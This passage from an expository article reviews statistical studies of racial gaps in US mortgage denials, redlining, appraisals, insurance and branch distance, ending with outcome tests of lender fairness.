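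The difference is much larger for debt. The Markup says applicants with debt-to-income ratios of 50% or more were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with the lowest ratios. If the low-debt group had a denial rate of 5%, an odds ratio of 46 would imply a rate of about 71% for the high-debt group, or 14 times as high.

Martinez also reports separate regressions for 959 metropolitan and smaller urban areas. Of these, 709 were too small to give meaningful results, and another 122 had unsuitable data or a poorly fitting model. That left 128, of which 89 had at least one minority group with a statistically significant odds ratio of 1.5 or more. Black applicants faced such a disparity in 71 of the 89. Among the ten largest areas, Chicago had the highest odds ratio for Black applicants, at 2.5, while New York and Riverside, California, had the lowest, at 1.6. The count of 89 provides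 little information about the 831 excluded areas. Reporting only significant results also tends to exaggerate disparities in smaller areas, where an estimate has to be large to be significant.

Industry groups objected that the analysis lacked credit scores and credit histories. The Markup acknowledged the omission but cited a survey in which almost 60% of bankers named high debt-to-income ratios as their biggest concern and only 10% named low credit scores. The survey doesn't answer the objection, because a factor can matter less than debt and still bias the estimate if it differs between the groups. In 2019, the median credit score of Black applicants for standard conventional loans was 35 points below that of White applicants.

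The Mortgage Bankers Association also objected to the exclusion of FHA loans, which serve many borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. The exclusion limits the study's conclusions about access to mortgages in general, but it doesn't explain why similar applicants for conventional loans had different outcomes. Two of the lenders that The Markup singled out, Fairway and Movement, said their own analyses contradicted its findings, but neither gave enough detail for an outsider to check.

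### Adding the credit score

Researchers at government agencies can test the industry's main objection with the confidential HMDA data. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (Ky and Lim, 2022), a Minneapolis Fed working paper, analyses 6.1 million applications from 2018 to 2020 for conventional 30-year home-purchase loans small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. The sample excludes applicants with credit scores below 620, loan-to-value ratios above 97% or debt-to-income ratios above 50%, so nearly everyone in it was a plausible borrower. Lenders denied 3.0% of White applicants and 7.4% of Black applicants.

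The raw gap between Black and White applicants was 4.5 percentage points. Controls for income, loan amount, the two ratios, state and month reduced it to 3.9 points, and adding the credit score reduced it to 2.9. Credit scores explained about a quarter of the gap that the other controls had left. Adding the score also reduced the Hispanic gap from 2.0 points to 1.5, but the Asian gap barely changed, at 2.2.

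Ky and Lim also ran a logistic regression that included credit scores and found an odds ratio of 1.8 for Black applicants, the same as The Markup's. A gap of about 3 percentage points and nearly double the odds of denial can therefore describe the same data. Because the samples differ, the matching odds ratios don't show that credit scores made no difference to The Markup's result.

The choice between percentage points and odds also affects which cities look worst. Ky and Lim found gaps of around 5 points between Black and White applicants' denial rates in both Chicago and New York, among the largest in the country, although New York's odds ratio was one of the lowest in The Markup's top ten. The studies use different controls, but the difference in measure alone could produce such a contrast. With an odds ratio of 1.6, the gap is 5 points if lenders deny 10% of similar White applicants and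 less than 2 points if they deny 3%.

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, used data from 2018 and 2019. Their main sample has 4.1 million applications for conventional 30-year purchase loans. Unlike Ky and Lim, they kept applicants with low scores and high debts. They controlled for only three financial factors, in increasingly flexible ways:

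| Controls | Black–White gap in denial rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Credit score, debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, each as a straight line | 4.8 |
| The same three factors, divided into narrow bands | 3.2 |
| All combinations of those bands | 3.2 |
| The same, plus the identity of the lender | 2.7 |

Replacing straight-line controls with bands reduced the gap by a third without adding any new information about the applicants. With a straight line, ten extra points of credit score have the same estimated effect at 610 as at 780. But lenders use cut-offs, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a score of at least 620 at the time.

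Comparing applicants within the same lender reduced the gap further. Minority applicants may be more likely to apply to lenders that are strict with everyone, or the groups may differ in unrecorded ways that affect which lender they choose. This control is appropriate for testing whether a lender treats its own applicants equally, but it excludes from the measured gap any harm from steering minority borrowers to stricter lenders.

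### How strong a missing factor would have to be

Even the confidential data omit some factors that lenders consider, such as savings left after the purchase and time in the current job. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev therefore used the specification with three separately banded controls to calculate how strong an omitted factor would have to be to explain the remaining gap.

Let a be the share of the remaining variation in denials that the omitted factor would explain, and let b be the share of the remaining variation in group membership that it would explain. "Remaining" means after accounting for the variables already in the model, including race in the case of denials. The factor could eliminate the gap if

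a × b/(1 − b) ≥ R²/(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the remaining variation in denials that group membership explains. For Black applicants R² is only 0.09%, so an omitted factor that explained about 2.9% of each kind of variation would be enough.

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev used credit score as a benchmark for judging whether 2.9% is a lot, since that depends on how much a real financial factor can explain. A factor as strong as credit score would not eliminate the Black or Hispanic gap, but one twice as strong would eliminate both. The Asian gap would remain even with a factor three times as strong.

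The paper's abstract concludes that factors as predictive as credit score "cannot explain the approval disparities", which is true only if it means explaining the whole gap. For the Hispanic gap, the paper gives the benchmark's strength as a = 4.52% and b = 0.74%, which makes the left side of the formula 0.034%. The right side is about 0.05%. Because the bias grows with the square root of the left side, such a factor could explain about four-fifths of the gap, reducing it from 2.0 points to about 0.4. The factor would have to be as informative as a credit score even after the model had accounted for the actual score, which is demanding for any single factor. Savings, job history and paperwork problems combined might come closer to that strength.

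### Comparing lenders with race-blind software

Bhutta and colleagues, economists in the Federal Reserve System, could also see the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. These systems consider some factors missing from HMDA, including savings and detailed credit history, but are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. The study covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate loans, including refinancing and government-backed loans.

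The software declined to recommend approval for 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants. Lenders denied 18% and 8%. The racial gap would therefore have been about as large if every lender had simply followed the software. But lenders often departed from it, denying about 7% of the applications it recommended and approving about 40% of those it didn't. Bhutta and colleagues estimated the gaps in lenders' denial rates before and after accounting for the recommendation and the applicant's finances:

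| Gap with White applicants (percentage points) | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Controlling for the software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also controlling for finances, county, month and lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The gap between Asian and White applicants widened after the first adjustment because the software assessed Asian applicants slightly more favourably. Leaving out a relevant factor can therefore hide a gap as well as create one.

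Bhutta and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on the software's recommendations to find out whether missing financial factors explained the remaining gaps. The software was still 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White applicants with the same recorded finances. Since it can't use race, the difference must come from factors it uses that are missing from the HMDA data. The gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants were close to zero.

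They then measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with White applicants, given their finances. The strictest third of lenders had an adjusted gap of 3.8 points between Black and White applicants, compared with 0.7 points for the most lenient third. For example, if fewer Black applicants have savings worth six months of payments, a lender that requires six months' savings will have a larger racial gap than one that requires two, even though it applies its rule to everyone. Black applicants to strict lenders did not appear riskier than those to lenient ones, so differences between the lenders' applicants are unlikely to explain the larger gap.

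This is good evidence that strict standards contribute to the gap, but it doesn't rule out discrimination at strict lenders. Their underwriters turn down more people whom other lenders would accept, which gives a biased underwriter more opportunities to treat applicants unequally. Missing financial factors are also a weaker explanation for Asian applicants. Strict lenders had larger gaps between Asian and White applicants too, although the software found almost no unrecorded difference in risk between the two groups. Any legitimate explanation would have to involve something the software doesn't assess. Lenders often cited incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify, but those problems may reflect how much help the lender gave.

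Other tests gave little sign of prejudice. The gap was no smaller at online lenders, where applicants have less personal contact with staff, or in markets with more competition. It was larger in areas with more racist internet searches, but so was the gap in the software's recommendations, which suggests that unrecorded financial differences were also larger there.

### How far the studies agree

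Among the studies of recent data with credit scores, the adjusted gaps between Black and White applicants are close to one another:

| Study | Applications | Raw gap (points) | Adjusted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ky and Lim | 6.1 million, 2018–2020 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Lewis-Faupel and Tenev | 4.1 million, 2018–2019 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Bhutta and colleagues | Nearly 9 million, 2018–2019 | 9.1 | 2.0 |

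When Ky and Lim controlled for the software's recommendation and dropped applications that hadn't gone through it, their gap also fell to 2.0 points. This agreement suggests the calculations are right, but it isn't independent confirmation, because all three studies use largely the same records and lack the same information.

The two gaps are similar in percentage points but differ relative to the denial rates. In Bhutta and colleagues' sample, removing 2 points from the Black denial rate would lower it from 18% to 16%, or by about a ninth. In Ky and Lim's, removing 2.9 points would lower it from 7.4% to 4.5%, or by nearly two-fifths. Race makes a larger relative difference among applicants who meet the usual standards, since few of them have an obvious financial reason for denial.

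Lewis-Faupel and Tenev overstate the relative gap when they describe Black applicants as more than 50% more likely to be denied than comparable White applicants. They appear to divide the adjusted gap of 2.7 percentage points by the denial rate for all White applicants, 5.3%. But White applicants with the same finances as the average Black applicant would be denied more often than that. If the denial rate for Black applicants is 13.7% and 2.7 points of it are unexplained, the rate for comparable White applicants is about 11%, and Black applicants are about 25% more likely to be denied.

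Studies without credit scores tend to find larger gaps because Black applicants' scores are about 40 points lower on average. Bhutta and colleagues report that the fields available before 2018 explain little of the racial disparity. In a 2021 draft of the paper, they contrast their results with a study that used neighbourhood-level proxies for credit scores and found gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points. That study also covered years when lenders denied many more applications, so missing scores are not the only reason for the difference. Missing scores also cannot explain why the Boston gap was so much larger, because Munnell and colleagues had detailed credit histories. Bhutta and colleagues attribute that difference to better compliance with fair lending law since 1990. This is plausible, but the effect of better compliance is hard to separate from that of the spread of automated underwriting.

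More recent work also finds a gap after accounting for credit scores. *The Case of Missing Mortgages*, a preliminary paper by HUD economist Dimova, estimates that lenders would have made about 290,000 more mortgages from 2018 to 2023, or about 48,000 a year, if they had denied minority applicants at the same rates as White applicants with similar measured risks. The estimate would equal the number of people harmed by discrimination only if the remaining gap had no legitimate cause, but Dimova suggests that missing employment and financial histories may explain part of it.

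### The case for an upper bound

The adjusted gap is an upper bound on unequal treatment if the omitted factors, taken together, make minority applicants riskier than White applicants with the same recorded finances. The regression then attributes some legitimate denials to race. Bhutta and colleagues called their gaps of 1 to 2 points "upper bounds" in the 2021 draft and wrote in the 2024 version that the gaps overstate the role of unequal treatment. The software's assessment of Black applicants supports treating the gap as an upper bound for them, but the evidence for doing so is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

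Even if unequal treatment caused the entire Black–White gap that remains after holding applicants' finances constant, it would explain only about a fifth of the raw gap in Bhutta and colleagues' data. That would still mean about 13,500 wrongful denials among the 676,000 Black applications over two years.

An individual lender's gap can exceed a bound on the national average, as Lewis-Faupel and Tenev point out. An average gap of 2 points could mean that every lender has a gap of 2 points, or that a fifth have a gap of 10 and the rest have none. Ky and Lim estimated separate gaps for the 50 largest lenders in their sample and found that a quarter were above 4.1 points. Some of this variation is chance, but a regulator could reasonably start with those lenders' files.

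### The case that the gap understates discrimination

The controls may reflect the effects of discrimination. If an employer pays a Black worker less because of race, the worker has a higher debt-to-income ratio and is more likely to be denied a mortgage. The regression attributes the denial to debt. Ky and Lim, and Bhutta and colleagues, acknowledge that income, credit scores and down payments can reflect unequal treatment earlier in life. Controlling for them is appropriate when asking whether the lender added to that disadvantage, but not when asking how much discrimination of every kind reduces access to mortgages.

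Controls can also hide unequal treatment by the lender, for example if a loan officer helps only White applicants document extra earnings. Bhutta and colleagues looked for this problem in a survey that asked borrowers to report their own income. Minority borrowers were no more likely than White borrowers to report a higher income than their lender had recorded. This is somewhat reassuring, but the survey covered only people who got a mortgage, so it missed anyone whose application failed because the lender had understated their income.

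Controlling for the software's recommendation is also debatable, because it can hide disparate impact. Suppose an underwriting system penalises people with short credit histories more than their risk of default justifies, and Black applicants more often have short histories. The system could have a disparate impact without using race. Once the regression controls for the recommendation, denials caused by that penalty no longer count towards the racial gap. The same applies to a lender's own minimum credit score or savings requirement. This isn't an error in Bhutta and colleagues' study, which set out to measure only disparate treatment, but their 2-point gap isn't evidence that the software or the lenders' rules are justified. Judging that requires evidence on whether the factors they use predict losses.

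Removing applicants from the sample can have a similar effect to adding a control. Ky and Lim exclude applicants with credit scores below 620, which makes the remaining applicants easier to compare but leaves out any unequal treatment of those excluded. They also warn that controlling for each combination of county and month may remove too much, because many combinations have no applicants from some racial groups. Adding those controls reduced their Black–White gap from 2.9 points to 2.6.

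All the recent regressions also include only applications that reached a decision, so they miss people whom lenders discouraged earlier. In an experiment that Lewis-Faupel and Tenev describe, Hanson and colleagues (2016) found that lenders were less likely to answer enquiries from people whose names suggested that they were Black. If discouragement leaves only the strongest Black applicants in the data, it can make the gap in denial rates look smaller. Bhutta and colleagues compared credit checks with later applications and found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minority borrowers more often, but their credit data included only people who already had a mortgage.

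Some unequal treatment may also occur between the application and the decision. Bhutta and colleagues found that, among borrowers with similar finances who got a loan, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. If applicants give up after such delays, HMDA records their applications as withdrawn or incomplete, and these regressions exclude them. The exclusion could matter because Meehan and Park found that Black applicants were more likely than comparable White applicants to have an incomplete application.

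## Whether the neighbourhood matters beyond the applicant

Lenders deny applications for homes in Black neighbourhoods more often than in most White ones, but a map of denial rates can't show whether they are reacting to the applicants or to the neighbourhood. They may treat Black applicants worse wherever the house is, or they may treat everyone who wants a house in a Black neighbourhood worse, including White applicants, which is redlining. Most applicants in Black neighbourhoods are Black, so either kind of discrimination can produce the same map.

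### Two lenders with the same map

Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications from a mostly White neighbourhood and 1,000 from a mostly Black one, and all the applicants have the same finances. Lender A reacts only to the applicant's race and Lender B only to the neighbourhood.

| Applicants | Applications | Lender A denies (%) | Lender B denies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, in the White neighbourhood | 900 | 10 | 11 |
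| Black, in the White neighbourhood | 100 | 20 | 11 |
| White, in the Black neighbourhood | 100 | 10 | 19 |
| Black, in the Black neighbourhood | 900 | 20 | 19 |

Both lenders deny 11% of applications in the White neighbourhood and 19% in the Black one. Their overall denial rates by race are also similar. Lender A denies 10% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants, while Lender B denies about 12% and 18%. They differ most clearly in how they treat the 200 people applying in a neighbourhood where most applicants are of another race.

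If a is the extra denial rate for Black applicants, n is the extra rate for the Black neighbourhood, and s is the difference between the neighbourhoods in the Black share of applicants, the gap on the map is

n + s × a

Here s is 0.8, so Lender A's 10-point penalty for Black applicants produces an 8-point gap between neighbourhoods. In a completely segregated city, s would be 1 and no amount of data could separate a from n.

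Many published comparisons report racial gaps and neighbourhood gaps separately. *Ethnic, Racial, and Neighborhood Mortgage Inequality* (Greenler, Loya and Briones, 2024) reports both for three Californian areas in 2021 and 2022. In Fresno, applications were 9 percentage points more likely to end in a denial or a high-cost loan in tracts where White residents were not the majority. Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants were also 7 to 22 points less likely than White applicants to get an ordinary loan. If the gap between applicants averaged 15 points, and these groups' share of applications were 50 points higher in those tracts than elsewhere, the applicant gap would account for 7.5 of the 9 points between tracts.

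### The Boston test

The Boston Fed's survey of 1990 applications was well suited to separating the two effects, because it recorded applicants' finances in detail and more than half of the minority applicants wanted homes in White areas. Tootell (1996), in *Redlining in Boston*, counted a tract as minority if more than 30% of its residents were Black or Hispanic. The raw denial rates were:

| | White tracts | Minority tracts |
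|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 10% of 2,185 | 17% of 58 |
| Black and Hispanic applicants | 24% of 396 | 33% of 286 |

Lenders denied both minority and White applicants more often in minority tracts, as redlining would predict. But applicants there also had lower incomes, weaker credit histories and smaller down payments. After adjusting for these and other differences, Tootell found that lenders denied applications in minority tracts 6 percentage points more often. When he added the applicant's race to the regression, the gap between tracts fell to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The gap between minority and White applicants was 7 points. He concluded that lenders seemed to discriminate against minority applicants wherever they applied, and that the evidence for redlining was weak.

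He also checked whether lenders were steering minority applicants towards minority tracts by treating them more favourably there than in White tracts, and found no sign of it.

The 2-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out redlining. Its standard error is about 2 points, so a true effect of 5 points would be compatible with the data. The estimate is imprecise because only 58 White applicants in the raw table wanted homes in minority tracts. Lenders denied ten of them, and four fewer denials would have brought their denial rate down to the 10% rate for White applicants elsewhere.

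### Redlining through mortgage insurance

Tootell did find a neighbourhood effect in private mortgage insurance, which covers part of the lender's loss if the borrower defaults. The borrower pays for it, usually when the down payment is under 20%. Lenders were more likely to require insurance from applicants buying in minority tracts than from applicants with similar finances buying elsewhere. The difference was larger among strong applicants, so the requirement looks more like an extra charge for buying in a minority neighbourhood than a way of giving weak applicants a second chance.

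Mortgage insurers can also turn applicants down, and the lender then almost always denies the loan. Tootell's main regression accounted for insurers' refusals separately. When he treated them as the lender's responsibility, the gap between tracts rose from 2 to 5 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. The result became significant when he replaced the 30% cut-off with each tract's exact minority share.

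Ross and Tootell (2000), in *Redlining, the Community Reinvestment Act, and Private Mortgage Insurance*, reused the Boston data to estimate separate neighbourhood effects for applicants with and without insurance. They could do this because lenders applied the usual rule loosely, and only about half of the applicants with down payments between 5% and 20% had sought insurance. Applicants without it were more likely to be denied in minority tracts and in low-income tracts. These tracts overlapped heavily, so Ross and Tootell included both types in the same regression and tried three definitions of low income. The table converts their estimates into denial rates for an uninsured applicant who would have a 10% chance of denial in a tract that was neither minority nor low-income.

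| Median income that defines a low-income tract | Denial rate in a low-income tract (%) | Denial rate in a minority tract (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below $32,000 | 17 | 13 |
| Below $39,000 | 10 | 19 |
| Below $46,000 | 10 | 18 |

Only the effect of tract income is statistically significant with the lowest income limit, and only the effect of racial composition is with either of the higher limits. The neighbourhood mattered for uninsured applicants under every definition, but it isn't clear from the data whether lenders were avoiding poor areas or minority ones. The distinction matters legally because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination based on a neighbourhood's racial composition, as Ross and Tootell note, but not on its income.

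For insured applicants, the disadvantage of low-income tracts disappeared and may have become an advantage. Ross and Tootell attribute this to the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which requires regulators to encourage banks to meet the credit needs of their local communities. A bank could improve its record by approving insured loans in poor areas while still refusing uninsured ones. This explanation fits the results, but the data cover a single year, so they can't show that the act changed behaviour. Ross and Tootell say they can't tell whether the results apply to later markets.

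### What newer data can answer

Automated underwriting leaves less room for a direct neighbourhood effect, since the systems that Bhutta and colleagues studied may not use the neighbourhood. Location can still matter through lenders' own rules, appraisals and insurance.

Ky and Lim, whose 2018–2020 data include credit scores, estimated the gap between White and minority applicants separately for tracts with different shares of residents of colour. The gaps were similar in most tracts. The main exception was that the gap between Black and White applicants was over half a percentage point wider in the tracts with the largest share of residents of colour. Black and Hispanic applicants also faced smaller gaps in high-income tracts.

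These results don't rule out redlining. If a lender's denial rate were 5 percentage points higher in Black neighbourhoods for Black and White applicants alike, the gap between the two groups would be the same in every neighbourhood. Ky and Lim's comparison would not detect this, because they tested whether the penalty for being a Black applicant depends on the neighbourhood. Tootell mainly tested whether the neighbourhood itself carries a penalty.

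Other recent work measures how many loans a neighbourhood gets. WJLA's *Historic redlining continues to color mortgage odds, wealth opportunities today* (2026) reports an analysis by the non-profit National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which found that areas federal maps once marked "hazardous" received about 40% as many loans as areas marked "best". A disparity remained after adjusting for vacancy, owner-occupancy and the age of the housing. Park (2024) found that lenders covered by the Community Reinvestment Act lag behind the rest of the market in formerly redlined areas. Unlike denial rates, loan counts can reveal lenders who never seek business in a neighbourhood. But the counts also fall when fewer people want to buy there, so they can't show that lenders refused anyone.

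### A local redlining index

The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Measures of Bias in Mortgage Lending* (2022) describes an index that compares each neighbourhood with the rest of its metropolitan area. The researchers place a point at the centre of every census block group, which is smaller than a tract, and widen a circle around it until it contains at least four approved and four denied applications. They run a logistic regression on all applications in the metropolitan area, adjusting for the ratio of loan amount to income and usually for the applicant's sex. The index is the odds ratio of denial for properties inside the circle compared with those outside.

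The moving window does not depend on any one set of tract boundaries, but the smallest windows give imprecise results. In a window with four denials and 36 approvals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a third of the estimated odds ratio to nearly three times it. The regression also lacks credit scores, debt-to-income ratios and loan-to-value ratios.

The researchers deliberately leave out the applicant's race because they want to measure bias against a location "regardless of the race or ethnicity of the applicant". Leaving race out has the opposite effect. For Lenders A and B in the first example, the odds ratio for the Black neighbourhood is the same:

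(0.19/0.81) / (0.11/0.89) ≈ 1.9

Lender A ignores the neighbourhood, yet its index suggests severe redlining. If the regression included the applicant's race, Lender A's odds ratio would fall to 1 and Lender B's would stay at 1.9. The Medical College of Wisconsin reports that neighbourhoods with high index values also have larger shares of residents of colour. This would be true even if all lenders behaved like Lender A, so it doesn't confirm that the index detects redlining.

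The index can still serve the project's purpose of studying health. A home seller in the Black neighbourhood loses as many buyers because of Lender A as because of Lender B, and the neighbourhood loses as much investment. A companion index compares Black and White applicants within each window, and a high value would suggest that lenders are reacting to applicants. For an audit of redlining, putting race and location into one regression would be simpler.

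### Local risk and house prices

Even a regression that includes both race and location can make a reasonable response to risk look like redlining. A lender that forecloses on a house recovers only what the house sells for. If it lent $270,000 on a $300,000 house and prices fall by 20%, the house sells for $240,000 and the lender loses $30,000 before costs. A lender therefore has a legitimate reason to be cautious where prices are unstable.

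In Boston, Tootell measured this risk with the ratio of rents to property values in each tract. A high ratio suggests that investors doubt the rents will last, so they won't pay much for the buildings. He found that lenders denied more applications where the ratio was high. Vacancy, boarded-up buildings and low tract income made no clear difference once he accounted for applicants' finances, although he did not consider insured and uninsured applicants separately.

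Discrimination can also cause price risk. If banks avoid a neighbourhood, fewer people can buy there, prices weaken, and the next lender sees a risky area. A lender cannot legally use the race of the residents to predict prices, even if the prediction is accurate. Tootell points out that discrimination based on accurate group averages is as illegal as discrimination based on prejudice.

Hurst, Keys and colleagues (2016), in *Regional Redistribution through the US Mortgage Market*, found large and predictable regional differences in default risk. Interest rates on otherwise identical loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the largest buyers of mortgages, did not reflect these differences, though rates in the private market did. Hurst and colleagues point to political pressure as a likely reason for the uniform rates.

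A lender that sells its loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac passes on most of the default risk, so it has less reason to deny applications in risky places. But a lender that keeps the risk and has to charge the same rate everywhere may refuse the loan instead. An auditor should therefore separate the loans a lender sells from those it keeps. If denial rates in minority tracts are just as high for the loans it sells, local price risk is a poor explanation for the denials.

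### Appraisals and collateral

A house's appraised value can affect whether a lender approves the mortgage. Suppose a buyer offers $300,000 for a house and wants to borrow $270,000, or 90% of the price. Lenders calculate the loan-to-value ratio from the price or the appraisal, whichever is lower. If the appraiser values the house at $280,000, the ratio rises to 96%. A lender with a 95% limit will deny the application unless the buyer adds $4,000 to the down payment.

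The denial is reasonable if the house is worth $280,000. If the appraiser lowered the value because of who lives nearby, the lender has passed on the appraiser's discrimination, even though it applies the same limit to every applicant. A regression that controls for the loan-to-value ratio treats the two cases alike because the ratio is calculated from the appraised value.

Denials that cite collateral appear to account for about a sixth of the raw gap in denial rates between Black and White applicants. The Minneapolis Fed's *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities* shows that lenders cited insufficient collateral in 25.0% of denials of White applicants and 19.4% of denials of Black applicants. These shares alone hide collateral's contribution to the gap, because lenders deny Black applicants far more often. In Ky and Lim's sample, the denial rates were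 3.0% for White applicants and 7.4% for Black applicants. Multiplying the shares by these rates implies that about 0.75% of White applicants and 1.4% of Black applicants received a denial that cited collateral. The two sets of figures cover slightly different years, and neither shows whether the appraisals were fair or where the houses were.

Appraisals are less reliable where few houses sell, because the appraiser has few recent prices to compare. Lenders may then hesitate to lend there, which keeps sales low and later appraisals uncertain. Ross and Tootell tested this by adding an indicator for tracts with fewer than 25 applications, and their results did not change. They left the indicator out of their main regressions because redlining could itself cause the low number of applications.

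### Insurance and flood risk

Costly home insurance can push a borrower over a lender's debt-to-income limit. For a borrower earning $6,000 a month, an extra $300 in monthly premiums raises the ratio from 40% to 45%, enough for denial at a lender with a 43% limit. Banks generally can't lend on a house in a mapped high-risk flood zone unless it has separate flood insurance, so two otherwise identical applicants can get different decisions if their houses are on opposite sides of a flood zone boundary.

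A lender has good reason to count insurance premiums, since the borrower has to pay them. But if insurers charge more in minority neighbourhoods than their losses justify, as ProPublica found for car insurance in Chicago, the excess pushes some applicants over the lender's debt-to-income limit, and they are denied mortgages. HMDA data can't separate fair premiums from unfair ones, because they record only the total debt-to-income ratio. The public file doesn't show whether a house is in a flood zone either, and its census tract isn't enough to tell, because one tract can include both a riverbank and a hill.

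### Distance to a branch

The working paper *Going the Distance?* (2025) has some of the most detailed evidence on bank branches. It combines the 2022 HMDA file with mobile phone locations that show how far a bank's customers live from the branches they visit. It covers over 500,000 applications to 827 banks and compares banks that lend in the same tract. Doubling the distance between a bank and its customers raises the chance of rejection by 3.7 percentage points for White applicants and 7.1 points for minority applicants. The effect is concentrated in large banks and in loans that are hard to sell, such as home improvement loans.

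The distance is an average for all of a bank's customers in a county, not the applicant's own. This prevents an applicant's choice of bank from determining the measure, but a bank with distant customers may differ from its competitors in other ways. If it doesn't want much business in the county, it may both have few branches there and be stricter with applicants. The researchers try to solve this by predicting each bank's distance from its market share in 2007. That works only if the old market share affects approvals through distance alone, which is doubtful because a bank's interest in a county can last for years.

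Proximity may help applicants for reasons unrelated to prejudice, since staff who meet a borrower may learn things that a credit report leaves out. The researchers favour the explanation that contact reduces prejudice, because minority applicants gained most from proximity in counties with more hate crime and less social trust. Such counties differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

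US banks closed 17,167 branches between 2013 and 2022. Of majority-Black areas, 10.1% are "banking deserts", with no branch nearby, compared with 6.4% of areas nationwide. If distance from a branch reduces approvals, closures can harm Black applicants more than others even when a bank closes branches only because they lose money. A bank that chooses its branch locations to avoid Black neighbourhoods is redlining, even if it treats every application equally.

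### When controlling for place hides redlining

The usual way to remove all these local differences is to give each tract its own term in the regression, called a fixed effect. The regression then compares applicants only with others in the same tract. Munnell and colleagues did this in their Boston study to isolate the effect of the applicant's race. This is a sound test for discrimination against applicants, but it can't detect redlining. Lender B from the first example denies 19% of both Black and White applicants in the Black neighbourhood and 11% of both in the White one. It would pass, because the fixed effects absorb the 8-point difference between the neighbourhoods.

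Controlling for a single local trait can hide redlining too. Suppose Lender B starts denying applications 8 percentage points more often wherever more than 5% of homes are vacant, and only the Black neighbourhood is above that limit. A regression that controls for vacancy will find no effect of racial composition, yet the lender may have chosen vacancy because it tracks race. Even if vacancy predicts some losses, they might justify a difference of only 2 points, and the regression would still attribute all 8 to vacancy.

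An auditor who left out every local trait would wrongly blame lenders for responding to real risks. Auditors should therefore report the neighbourhood gap with and without each disputed control, ideally after a regulator has said which controls are legitimate. These controls can affect the result. Before Ross and Tootell separated insured from uninsured applicants, they found that the effect of a minority tract was statistically significant without controls for local risk, but only marginally significant with them.

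## What loan defaults add, and six definitions of fairness

A regression can show that lenders deny one group more often than another with the same recorded finances, but it can't show whether the extra denials match a higher risk of default. That requires data on who repaid, which HMDA data don't include. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) links applications to repayment records and uses them to compare six definitions of fairness. It finds that lenders are unfair to Black applicants under some definitions and slightly lenient towards them under others.

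### Linking applications to repayment

Elzayn and colleagues started with the Federal Reserve's confidential HMDA file for 2004 to 2023. They took repayment data from McDash, a commercial dataset of monthly records from the largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect borrowers' payments. McDash has no data on race, and neither dataset names the borrower, so they matched loans on date, amount, ZIP code, purpose and type, and kept only unique matches. After they removed extreme values, 39.3 million loans made from 2004 to 2021 remained.

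A loan counts as a default if the borrower falls at least 90 days behind within 24 months. By this measure, 8.3% of Black, 5.5% of Hispanic, 2.3% of White and 1.8% of Asian borrowers defaulted. The McDash data cover about two-thirds of the servicing market, and the Philadelphia Fed warns that they may not represent the whole market.

Denied applicants have no repayment record. Suppose 100 people apply, the lender approves 85, and 5 of those default. If none of the 15 denied applicants would have repaid, the lender approved 100% of the people who would have repaid (80 of 80). If all 15 would have, it approved 84% (80 of 95). The true share could be anywhere in that range, and more data on approved loans can't narrow it.

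The study also assumes that a borrower's likelihood of default doesn't depend on which lender makes the loan, and that race doesn't help predict default once all the lender's information about the applicant is considered. Under the second assumption, Black applicants may still be riskier on average, but only because of other factors that the lender can see.

### The outcome test and its flaw

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging lenders by the results of their decisions. If a lender demands more of Black applicants, the ones it approves should default less often than its White borrowers. This outcome test avoids the main weakness of regressions on denials, which is that the researcher must know everything the lender knew about each applicant.

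The test can fail because it uses the average borrower, while a lender's standard affects only applicants near the cut-off. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain the problem with hypothetical police searches and find that it also misleads in real data on traffic stops. Here is a mortgage version, with 1,000 applicants in each group:

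| Chance of default | Applicants in Group A | Applicants in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 300 |
| 6% | 100 | 200 |
| 9% | 100 | 200 |
| 20% | 100 | 300 |

If the lender approves everyone with a risk below 10%, 2.4% of Group A's borrowers and 4.7% of Group B's will default. The outcome test suggests that the lender favours Group B, although both groups face the same cut-off. Now suppose the lender discriminates against Group B by lowering the cut-off for that group to 7%. Group B's default rate falls to 3.0%, which is still higher than Group A's, so the test still wrongly suggests that the lender favours Group B.

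Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a more cautious rule: infer discrimination only if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate among approved borrowers. They prove that the inference is correct if the mix of the two groups shifts steadily in one direction as the chance of repayment rises. This condition held approximately in data from an online lender, but it can fail when lenders are better at predicting repayment in one group than in the other. In one of their examples, both groups face the same 50% cut-off, but one has a lower approval rate (38% against 50%) and a higher repayment rate (67% against 62%), so the rule wrongly indicates discrimination.

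This rule is inconclusive on the national mortgage data because Black applicants are approved less often, but approved Black borrowers also repay less often.

### Finding borrowers near the cut-off

Comparing only borrowers whom lenders barely approved would avoid the problem with averages. In the example, the riskiest approved borrowers have a 9% chance of default in both groups under the equal cut-off. Under the discriminatory one, the figures are 9% for Group A and 6% for Group B, which correctly shows that lenders held Group B to a stricter standard.

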